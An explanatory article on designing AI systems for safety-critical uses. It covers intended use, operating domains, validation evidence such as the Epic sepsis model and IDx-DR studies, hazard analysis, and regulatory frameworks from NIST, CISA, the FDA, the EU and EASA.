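# Designing AI systems for safety-critical work: intended use, operating limits, testing and fail-safe behaviour

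## What a tested role is and why its limits matter

Work is safety-critical when a failure in it can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. Landing an aircraft and choosing the dose of a drug are examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in such work, and most of them are built by training, in which a developer adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes the rules by which the trained model reaches an answer, so engineers learn how it behaves mainly by testing it. Each test result applies to the particular inputs and conditions used in that test.

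A system's *tested role* is the part of its intended use and operating domain that test evidence covers. The intended use is the written statement of what the system does, for whom, where, and what decision its output bears on. The operating domain is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, such as weather, lighting or type of patient. People in driving and aviation call it the operational design domain, or ODD. If a manufacturer lists snow in a product's operating domain but nobody has tested the product in snow, snow is outside the tested role.

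In a runway detector, for example, a camera on an aircraft films the ground ahead during landing, and software marks the runway in each image so that the crew or the flight system can judge whether the aircraft is lined up with it. If the software misses the runway or marks a taxiway as one, there is little time to recover because the aircraft is near the ground.

A hospital dosing assistant fails more quietly. It is a language model, software that produces text, and it answers staff questions about doses from the hospital's approved drug guide. Its dangerous error is a fluent, plausible answer that happens to be the adult dose when the patient is a newborn. (The assistant is an invented illustration, and so are any figures attached to it.)

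### Four definitions and what they leave out

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of these terms from international standards. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". Reliability is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness, or generalizability, is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", bring about a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

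Three of the four definitions require someone to specify the use, the conditions or the length of time. "The detector is reliable" is incomplete without those details, just as "the bridge holds" is incomplete without a load. Suppose the detector finds the runway in nearly all of several thousand daylight images. That result is objective evidence that it meets a requirement about daylight approaches. Nobody has validated the detector for night approaches, so there is no evidence either way about how well it works at night.

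Even a robust system has a limited tested role. NIST wants robustness to extend to uses that nobody anticipated at the start, but the evidence for it still comes from circumstances that testers chose. If they add glare, rain and worn paint to the trials and the detector still works, the tested role has grown but is still limited. NIST partly acknowledges this by also asking that a system in an unexpected setting perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people. That requirement would be unnecessary if robustness could ever be complete.

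No real case exactly repeats a test, so tests are useful only if their results apply to new cases. They do when there is reason to think that the new cases resemble the tested ones in whatever respects affect the error rate. Random sampling from the same population gives such a reason. In older kinds of engineering, so does physics, because a known law connects the loads that engineers tried on a beam with the loads they did not try. Trained models seldom offer an equivalent, because their developers usually do not know which features of an image or a question drive the output. A test result therefore does not *by itself* justify conclusions about conditions outside the test. Those conclusions need a separate argument with its own evidence.

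NIST says that accuracy figures should always come with realistic test sets that represent expected use, and with details of the test method.

### When live data differ from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Testing can miss it because developers commonly collect one body of data, train on most of it and test on the rest, so any gap in the training data is also a gap in the test.

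In a hypothetical example, engineers test a runway detector on 10,000 images and then install it at an airport where the weather differs from that in the images.

| Condition | Test images | Runways missed in the test | Share of live approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 9 (0.1%) | 45% |
| Haze | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50% |
| Snow on the ground | 0 | no figure | 5% |

The miss rate in the test report is 59 in 10,000, or 0.59%. The live miss rate is the average of the miss rates in all conditions, weighted by each condition's share of live use. Clear weather contributes 0.45 × 0.1% and haze contributes 0.50 × 5%, which together come to about 2.5%. That is more than four times the reported figure, even though the model has not changed and the testers counted correctly.

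Snow adds 5% of its own miss rate to the overall live rate. The test puts no bound on the miss rate in snow, so it could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the overall live rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%. Engineers know the miss rate in haze and can reweight it for each airport, provided they kept separate counts (NIST suggests breaking accuracy results down by data segment). They can't do this for snow because the miss rate there is unknown, so someone has to collect images of snowy runways.

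Shift can also change the right answers while the inputs stay the same. If the hospital's pharmacists halve the maximum dose of a drug in their guide, staff will keep asking the dosing assistant the same questions, but last month's correct answer is now an overdose. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists this kind of change among the risks particular to AI, noting that training data may change over time, sometimes suddenly, with effects on the system that are hard to understand.

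### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment with fluids and antibiotics lowers mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model into its product to warn clinicians of patients at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record, which Epic had developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model therefore reached hospitals with a good deal of test evidence, but that evidence came from the vendor itself.

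University of Michigan researchers carried out what they described as the first independent check of the model. Their retrospective cohort study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), used the records of 27,697 adults admitted to the university's hospital system, Michigan Medicine, between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. The researchers compared the model's scores with what had happened to each patient. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays, about 7%.

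The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation and other data. The researchers found 0.63, as the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

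An AUC measures how well a model ranks cases across all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one score at which the alarm goes off. Michigan Medicine had picked a score within the range that Epic suggested. At that threshold, Fierce Healthcare reported, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alarm in 83% of the stays without sepsis (its specificity). Those percentages imply that it flagged about 840 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missed about 1,700, and raised about 6,100 false alarms. Only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, which agrees with the positive predictive value of 12% that the researchers reported.

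Some of the other figures are misleading on their own. The negative predictive value was 95%, meaning that 95% of the patients the model did not flag had no sepsis. But 93% of all stays were free of sepsis, so the absence of an alert added very little reassurance. MedCity News (2021) wrongly described the AUC as the model classifying patients correctly 63% of the time. At Michigan's threshold, the share of correct classifications works out at about 80%. A model that never raised an alarm would have reached 93% but missed every case of sepsis. Andrew Wong, the first author, gave MedCity News a more useful summary, saying that the model fired often "but only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

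In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap between 0.63 and the vendor's figures to a difference in definitions. He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. In NIST's terms, Epic had evidence for one requirement (predicting what the billing record will show), while hospitals were relying on the model for another (predicting which patient is becoming septic). Distribution shift may also have contributed, since the model was developed on a different population from the Michigan patients, but a study at one hospital system cannot show how much of the gap came from each cause.

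*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published external validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic reported. Some of this spread may come from differences in method, since some researchers score each patient once and others score every prediction the model makes during a stay. Even so, a hospital that had read only the most favourable of these studies would have had a poor guide to how the model would perform on its own wards.

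Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, released in November 2022, so the 2021 result does not describe the current product. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed weights, while the second is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) that trains on local data. Its target is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. These changes concern both suspected causes of the Michigan result, the patients and the definition.

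The update seems to have helped. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 inpatient encounters at four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The hospitals and period differ from those behind the earlier AUC of 0.63, so the new model may not account for the whole rise. The study also found high variability between institutions, a low positive predictive value and a high burden of alerts, and it recommends that each institution validate the model locally.

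### NIST's framework and where it stands

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is an attempt to organise the many tasks besides local validation. The agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives the release date as 26 January 2023 and describes the framework as intended for voluntary use. The framework is attractive because it applies to any sector, but this also limits it for safety-critical work, since it lists outcomes and leaves each organisation to set the numbers. Where a system could cause serious injury or death, however, NIST calls for the most urgent priority and the most thorough risk management process.

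The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, each of which can become a set of tests:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST presents "valid and reliable" as the base for its other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that these characteristics often conflict. For instance, making a model easier to interpret may reduce its predictive accuracy.

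Besides the characteristics, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions that group an organisation's work. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance, which is how much remaining risk the organisation has decided to accept. *Map* establishes the context: the purpose, users, setting and possible harms. *Measure* covers testing before deployment and regularly during operation, and *manage* covers the response to the results. NIST says that the actions under these functions are not a checklist and need not be done in order, though it expects most users to start with *map* once governance is in place.

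Under *measure*, NIST applies the idea of a tested role by asking organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment and to document the limits on how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development. It also asks them to show that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A system's knowledge limits are the bounds beyond which its output is not known to be reliable. Snow is beyond the limits of the runway detector in the table above.

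NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's note above the text. This will affect the *govern* function, which has a category on workforce diversity, but not the definitions of validation, reliability, robustness or safety.

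A planned profile that would adapt the framework to critical infrastructure is more relevant to operators of power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. NIST released a concept note for it, Sheh and Stanley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), on 7 April 2026. The two-page note describes plans for the profile and sets no requirements yet. The profile would include guidance on deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. One of the note's example systems is a plant monitor that its operators watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity".

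NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the profile as a concept note. The page's title is recent, as US agencies have written "super intelligence" for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A team that starts a safety-critical project now has version 1.0 to work from, and would do well to record which version it used.

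## Writing the intended use and deciding whether to use AI

A safety-critical AI project starts with a written statement of intended use, because every later test refers back to it. In NIST's framework this work belongs to the *map* function. NIST numbers the outcomes of that function, and five of them matter most here:

- MAP 1.1: the team understands and documents the intended purposes, users, setting and applicable laws.
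- MAP 1.5: the organisation decides on its risk tolerance and documents it.
- MAP 2.2: the team documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output.
- MAP 3.3: the team specifies the targeted scope of application.
- MAP 3.5: the organisation defines its processes for human oversight.

NIST expects an organisation to know enough after mapping to make an initial go/no-go decision. A practical order is to name the decision and the people involved, say what the output may be used for, list the likely misuse, analyse the hazards, set the risk tolerance, choose how much the system does on its own, and then decide whether to go ahead.

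### From a vague statement to a usable one

A first draft of the hospital dosing assistant's intended use might read, "The assistant supports clinical staff with medication questions." This includes a question about a newborn's antibiotic and one about which of two painkillers to prescribe. It excludes almost nothing, so no set of test questions could cover it.

A usable version fills in the details. The entries below are illustrative, like the assistant itself.

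| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | What dose to give of a drug that a doctor has already chosen |
| Users | Nurses, doctors and pharmacists who have completed the hospital's training |
| People affected | Inpatients aged 18 or over |
| Setting | General wards, but not intensive care, maternity or the emergency department |
| Permitted use | Finding the dose in the approved drug guide and checking it on the linked page |
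| Excluded uses | Choosing a drug, dosing children or newborns, programming an infusion pump |
| Response to an excluded question | Give no dose and pass the question to the duty pharmacist |

Testers can now write questions inside these limits and others just outside them, and count the wrong responses to each. A nurse can tell from the same entries when to phone the pharmacist. Leaving out children makes the assistant less useful, but the hospital can add them once it has evidence about them.

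Naming the decision often reveals a requirement that a description of the function would miss. The camera system's function is "The system detects runways", while the decision it supports is described by "The crew uses the output to judge whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway it is cleared to land on". At an airport with two parallel runways, a detector that marks the wrong one has still detected a runway, so it would pass a test of the first statement but fail a test of the second.

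### Foreseeable misuse and hazards

Excluding a use in the intended-use statement does not prevent it. Foreseeable misuse is any use outside the statement that is likely given how people ordinarily behave, even without bad intent. For example, a nurse who normally works on a general ward may cover a shift in maternity and stay logged in, a tired doctor may ask which antibiotic to choose, and staff who have seen a hundred correct answers may stop opening the linked page. For each such case, the team can change the design, train the staff, or add the case to the tests. Telling people not to misuse the assistant is the weakest measure, because those most likely to misuse it are in a hurry.

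A list of misuses still leaves out accidents in which everybody behaves reasonably. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is a method for finding those. It has four steps:

1. The team names a loss and the hazard that can lead to it. Here the loss is injury to a patient, and the hazard is that a patient receives a dose outside the range that is safe for that patient.
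2. The team draws the control structure, meaning who or what directs each part of the work and what information comes back. Pharmacists maintain the guide, the assistant answers from it, and the nurse reads the answer and gives the drug. The patient's chart and condition then tell the nurse what happened.
3. The team takes each action in the drawing and asks when it would be unsafe, using four standard prompts.
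4. The team works out how each unsafe action could come about and writes a requirement to prevent it.

Applied to the action "state a dose", the prompts in step 3 might produce the following.

| Prompt | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| The action happens when it should not | The assistant states an adult dose for a newborn |
| The action does not happen when it should | The assistant gives no dose of an urgent antidote, and the nurse keeps rephrasing the question instead of phoning |
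| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant states the daily dose before the nurse has given the larger starting dose |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The answer breaks off before the instruction to halve the dose after two days |

Step 4 for the newborn might run as follows. The nurse covering maternity types the name of an antibiotic and the word "dose". She does not mention the patient's age because she has just been looking at the baby. The assistant has no access to the patient's record, finds the adult page and quotes it correctly. The answer does not mention adults, so the nurse assumes it applies to her patient.

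No component has failed in this scenario. The assistant quoted the guide accurately, and a test of quotation accuracy would have marked the answer correct. The resulting requirements concern the links between the components: the assistant must ask for age and weight before it states a dose, must show the patient group beside the dose, and must not open on maternity workstations. STPA does not produce probabilities, and its results depend on how well the people doing the analysis know the ward.

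### Setting the risk tolerance

Next, the hospital has to set its risk tolerance. NIST's *Manage*, a page of the framework's playbook, describes risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. It lists industry practice, the organisation's values and the law among the influences on tolerance, and the hospital has to turn these into a number.

Suppose staff ask the assistant *N* questions a year, a share *p* of its answers contain a dangerous dose, and staff catch a share *c* of those before the drug reaches the patient. The expected number of dangerous doses that reach patients each year is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*). With an illustrative 200 questions a day, *N* is 73,000. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and staff catch nine in ten of these, about seven a year reach patients. If staff still catch nine in ten, a hospital that tolerates at most one a year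 needs *p* to be 1 in 7,300 or lower.

That figure depends heavily on *c*, which can change as staff behaviour changes. If staff come to trust the assistant and catch only half of the dangerous answers, the required error rate falls to 1 in 36,500, even though the software is the same. A hospital that measures *c* only in the first month may therefore exceed its tolerance without noticing.

The hospital also needs to know how often staff currently get doses wrong when they look them up themselves. Without that baseline, it might reject an assistant that would reduce injuries or accept one that would increase them. It should also set a separate tolerance for each type of harm, so that a tenfold overdose is not averaged with a slightly late painkiller.

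### Advising, acting with approval and acting alone

The dosing assistant could display a dose for a nurse to check, which is advice. It could fill in a prescription that takes effect when a doctor confirms it, which is action with approval. Or it could set an infusion pump by itself. A wrong dose is more dangerous in each successive case because fewer people have a chance to notice it.

Approval protects patients only if the person approving has the time and independent information to disagree. A doctor who sees a completed form and a "confirm" button may have neither. On an aircraft, time is the tighter limit. An airliner on final approach covers roughly 70 metres a second, so it travels about 210 metres if the crew needs three seconds to question the runway marking. A designer who relies on the crew to catch the detector's errors has to show that they can do so in the time available, using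 another source for comparison.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025) states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This term means the computers that run physical processes, such as dams, water treatment and power generation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance jointly with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can fabricate plausible but false responses.

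This guidance is based on expert judgement rather than experimental evidence, and it applies to industrial plants, not hospitals. CISA and its partners still expect plants to use language models, mainly in business systems on data that has left the control network, and to use smaller predictive models closer to the machinery. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

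The agencies warn, however, that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. Keeping a person in the loop therefore becomes less effective over time unless that person keeps practising. The reasoning supports having the dosing assistant give advice with the guide page visible, and is a strong argument against letting a language model set the pump.

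### IDx-DR, a product with a narrow role

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The IDx-DR software checks for it in photographs taken at primary care offices, which usually have no eye specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, meaning that a clinician does not also have to interpret the image.

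Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of that decision. Health care providers may use the software to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. The warnings exclude screening for diabetes, glaucoma or any other disease.

The software can return three results, and the FDA's summary attaches an action to each:

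- *More than mild retinopathy detected*: the provider refers the patient to an eye specialist immediately.
- *Not detected*: the provider strongly encourages the patient to take the test again at a suitable time.
- *Insufficient quality*: the provider repeats the test immediately or refers the patient.

If the software still gives no result after drops have widened the pupils, the patient should see a specialist, because the cause may be a cataract or sight-threatening disease.

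The evidence for this role came from a trial in the same setting, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a wider set of images of each patient with different equipment, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's output. The developer had locked the software before the trial began. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the system's maker, so this was the company's own evidence, though the target scores and independent grading limited its room to make choices that favoured the product.

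Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures and 819 had both a grade from the readers and a disease result from the software. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. To include enough people with the disease, the trial had recruited some participants with poorly controlled blood sugar. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below the target.

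The software rejected the images of 33 people as "insufficient quality", and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that treated this result as "nothing found" would catch 173 of the 208 cases (83%), which is below the target, while a clinic that referred all 33 people would catch 183 (88%). The safety of the same software therefore depends on what staff do with each output, so a statement of intended use needs to include those actions as well as the possible outputs.

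An earlier and almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial mainly to a tougher comparison, because the trial's readers had wider, three-dimensional images from expert photographers, while the laboratory readers had only the same images as the software. They also note that enrolling patients as they came reduced the selection effects common in laboratory studies. A buyer who knew only the 97% figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in the trial it missed about 13.

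The trial also supports the warning about other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. This is not a defect in software designed to detect retinopathy, but patients would be wrong to take its result as proof that their eyes are healthy.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, still sells the product. Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* announced the new name and described the product as unchanged in function. The FDA cleared version 2.3 on 17 June 2022, according to RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II*. The FDA's *Indications for Use* for that version still allow only the Topcon NW400 camera. The company later wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, which covers less of the retina and with less contrast, so it could not assume the earlier results still applied. *Mitigation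 of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new preregistered study that the company ran at eight primary care sites in 2023.

The company has reported deployment in more than 1,000 clinics and accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, which describes this arrangement as exceptional. Few makers would accept liability for a product whose role they had not clearly defined.

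### How the law uses intended use

In US law, the intended use of software largely determines whether it is a medical device, because a device is defined as something intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Under FDA regulations, intended use means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, other statements and the product's design. A company that advertises a dosing tool to nurses therefore cannot avoid regulation by adding "information only" in small print.

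The intended use also determines what the maker must prove. For retinal diagnostic software, the FDA requires both clinical data supporting the stated indications and testing under the anticipated conditions of use, according to Innolitics. IDx would have had to run a broader trial if it had claimed a wider use.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar concept, the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both. They therefore have to consider the nurse who uses the system on the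 maternity ward, even if the instructions exclude newborns.

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under listed EU product laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on the Act's own list, which includes serving as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Aircraft equipment such as the runway detector is covered mainly by aviation law.

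The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act also covers organisations that repurpose a general system. If a hospital gives a general-purpose assistant a purpose that makes it high-risk, the hospital takes on the duties of a provider.

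### Do general models make narrow roles unnecessary?

Defining a narrow role for an AI system takes time, and can seem pointless when a capable general model is available. One general language model can discuss a newborn's dose, a drug interaction and a misspelt drug name in a single conversation. A hospital that buys a separate tool for each task has to test and update every tool and teach staff about it. General models also improve quickly, so a specialised product may be out of date before its maker finishes validating it.

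A narrow intended use can itself be dangerous. If the dosing assistant refuses to answer half of nurses' questions, some nurses will ask a consumer chatbot on their phones, which does not base its answers on an approved guide.

These are good arguments against narrow models but weaker ones against narrow roles, because an intended use limits the job, not the choice of model. The dosing assistant can run on the most capable general model available, and wide knowledge may well help it recognise that a question is about a newborn. The hospital still needs to know how often this version, with this guide and these nurses, produces a dangerous dose, which a high score on other tasks does not measure.

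Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*, make the same point about language models generally, arguing that success at individual tasks does not establish that a model is fit for use. Their taxonomy adds three domains to performance: how people interact with the model, its cost and speed, and how it follows policy and protects data. Performance itself includes whether the model answers identical questions consistently, which matters when the answer is a dose. The paper presents a framework and does not test general models against specialised ones.

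The medical evidence shows that specialisation alone doesn't prove much either. Epic's sepsis model had a single purpose and performed poorly at Michigan. IDx-DR scored ten points higher in the laboratory than in clinics. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports on a much larger check of specialised retinopathy software, which researchers carried out with the UK's National Health Service on more than 200,000 screening encounters. Of the 32 algorithms initially assessed, only eight met the criteria for the final analysis. Products with the same purpose evidently differ enough that each needs its own evidence.

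The same kind of comparison would show which system the hospital should use for dosing questions. The hospital could collect real questions from its wards, including some outside the intended use, and put them to a general model, a specialised product and the drug guide's existing search page. Pharmacists who did not know which system gave each answer would count the dangerous doses and the needless refusals. If the general model did best, the hospital should use it, within the role that the questions covered. The hospital would also have to record the model's version, because a supplier can replace a general model at any time for reasons unrelated to dosing.

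### Deciding whether to proceed

NIST points out that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem and asks organisations to consider workable non-AI alternatives. CISA and its partners likewise advise plant operators to check whether an established technology already meets the need before turning to something newer and more complex.

Their guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to increase equipment effectiveness by 10%. The only risk listed is that staff replace equipment too early. A team that copies the format should also list failures that the system does not predict, which are more likely to injure somebody.

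Deciding not to use AI can also do harm. Abràmoff and colleagues report that in the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, and more than 24,000 people lose some or all of their sight to retinopathy each year. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases that the reference standard identified. Those studies involved different patients from the IDx-DR trial, so the figures do not prove that the software is better than a specialist, but they do show that it should not be judged against perfection.

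Some evidence suggests that automated screening reaches more people. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up appointment as the comparison group. In the randomised ACCESS trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Attendance and completion are only steps towards saving sight, but screening cannot help people who don't complete it.

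The case for the dosing assistant is weaker. Without IDx-DR, many patients would get no examination, but hospital staff without the assistant can still open a drug guide or phone a pharmacist. A conventional calculator that takes drug, age and weight would give the same answer every time, and pharmacists could check its rules one by one. The assistant's advantage is that staff can ask it questions in ordinary language. The hospital should find out how much time this would save and how many errors it would prevent before accepting the added risk.

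If the saving is large, the hospital could reasonably start by building an assistant that only gives advice, is used only on adult wards, and always shows the guide page. If the saving is small, the hospital should improve the search page instead.

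## Specifying the operating domain

A statement of intended use can describe a setting as "general wards" or "during landing", but testers need more detail to decide whether a particular case counts. The operating domain restates the setting as limits on separate conditions, such as distance, angle or a patient's age. Testers use these limits to choose cases, and data engineers use them to decide which examples belong in the training set. In operation, the crew or monitoring software uses them to determine when to stop relying on the system's output.

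### From driving to aviation

Engineers first needed to specify an operating domain for cars, because a system that steers well on a dry motorway may be useless on an unlit mountain road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The standard's operational design domain (ODD) includes limits on place, time of day and weather.

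Two later standards made domains easier to write down and compare. PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2020, sorts a domain's attributes into scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, adds a common format for written definitions. Definitions in this format can still be imprecise. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* reports that existing definitions are often so ambiguous that engineers struggle to check whether a dataset contains the specified conditions.

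The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) borrowed the idea but uses two terms for it. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, uses *operational domain* (OD) for the conditions under which the whole system should work, and *operational design domain* (ODD) for the AI component alone. A car maker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's OD, which can confuse teams that read both automotive and aviation documents.

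EASA makes this split because a description of the whole system lacks the detail engineers need to select training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PYCASX, research software that advises pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. The OD for PYCASX includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the component that recommends climbing or descending needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its domain uses that difference instead. The component's domain also excludes buildings and terrain because other equipment warns about them.

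The component's domain can also be wider than the system's. Werner and colleagues note that training on a broader range of data can make a model perform better and more stably. For example, a runway detector might be trained on steeper approaches than its aircraft will fly.

None of EASA's AI material is binding yet. Issue 02 is guidance, although the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA began formal rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It describes the notice as a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to incorporate the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation.

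In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list a second notice among its recent publications. The agency has also drafted Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds further AI techniques and covers operations with a remote human user or none. EASA (2026) accepted comments on that draft until 12 August. The expectations for a team designing a runway detector now may still change, so the team should record which issue of the concept paper it followed.

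### Writing the runway detector's domain

To specify an operating domain, engineers list the parameters with a range for each (the *taxonomy*) and state how the parameters depend on one another (the *ontology*). They then list exclusions and name who or what can observe each parameter in operation.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives a short specification of the operating domain for a runway detector. It starts with six ranges that together define a "landing cone", the region where an aircraft on a realistic approach should be.

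| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll (tilt to one side) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |

The first three parameters locate the aircraft and the other three give its attitude. Because the position is given as angles, the range of sideways positions narrows as the aircraft approaches the runway. An angle of 4° puts the aircraft about 390 m to the side of the centreline at 3 nautical miles, but only about 10 m to the side at 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 m). A fixed limit of 390 m would have included an aircraft 150 m from the runway and 390 m to the side of the centreline, far out of line for landing.

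Dario and colleagues then set four conditions. For their experiment, they assume the aircraft gets its position from satellite positioning and its attitude from inertial sensors, which measure motion and rotation. The other observers in the table below are suggestions.

| Condition | What could observe it in flight |
|---|---|
| The runway has distinctive markings | An airport database, if somebody keeps it current |
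| The aircraft is inside the landing cone of one runway only | Position and attitude sensors, with a database of runway positions |
| The runway is fully visible in the image | The crew |
| There is clear daylight and no adverse weather | A clock for daylight, and airport weather reports or the crew for the rest |

The observer column shows problems that the conditions alone don't. Software that checks whether the runway is fully visible must first find the runway, which is also the detector's job, so both could easily be wrong at the same time. "Adverse weather" has no threshold, so two pilots could disagree about whether light rain counts. A measurable version would state a minimum visibility in metres and a maximum rate of rainfall.

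The single-runway condition can also exclude the first part of an approach. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways 300 m apart, with their near ends level. An aircraft lined up with one of them is also within 4° of the other until it is about 4.3 km from the runway, so the approach starts outside the domain and enters it partway down. The crew needs to know that the detector's output is unsupported until then.

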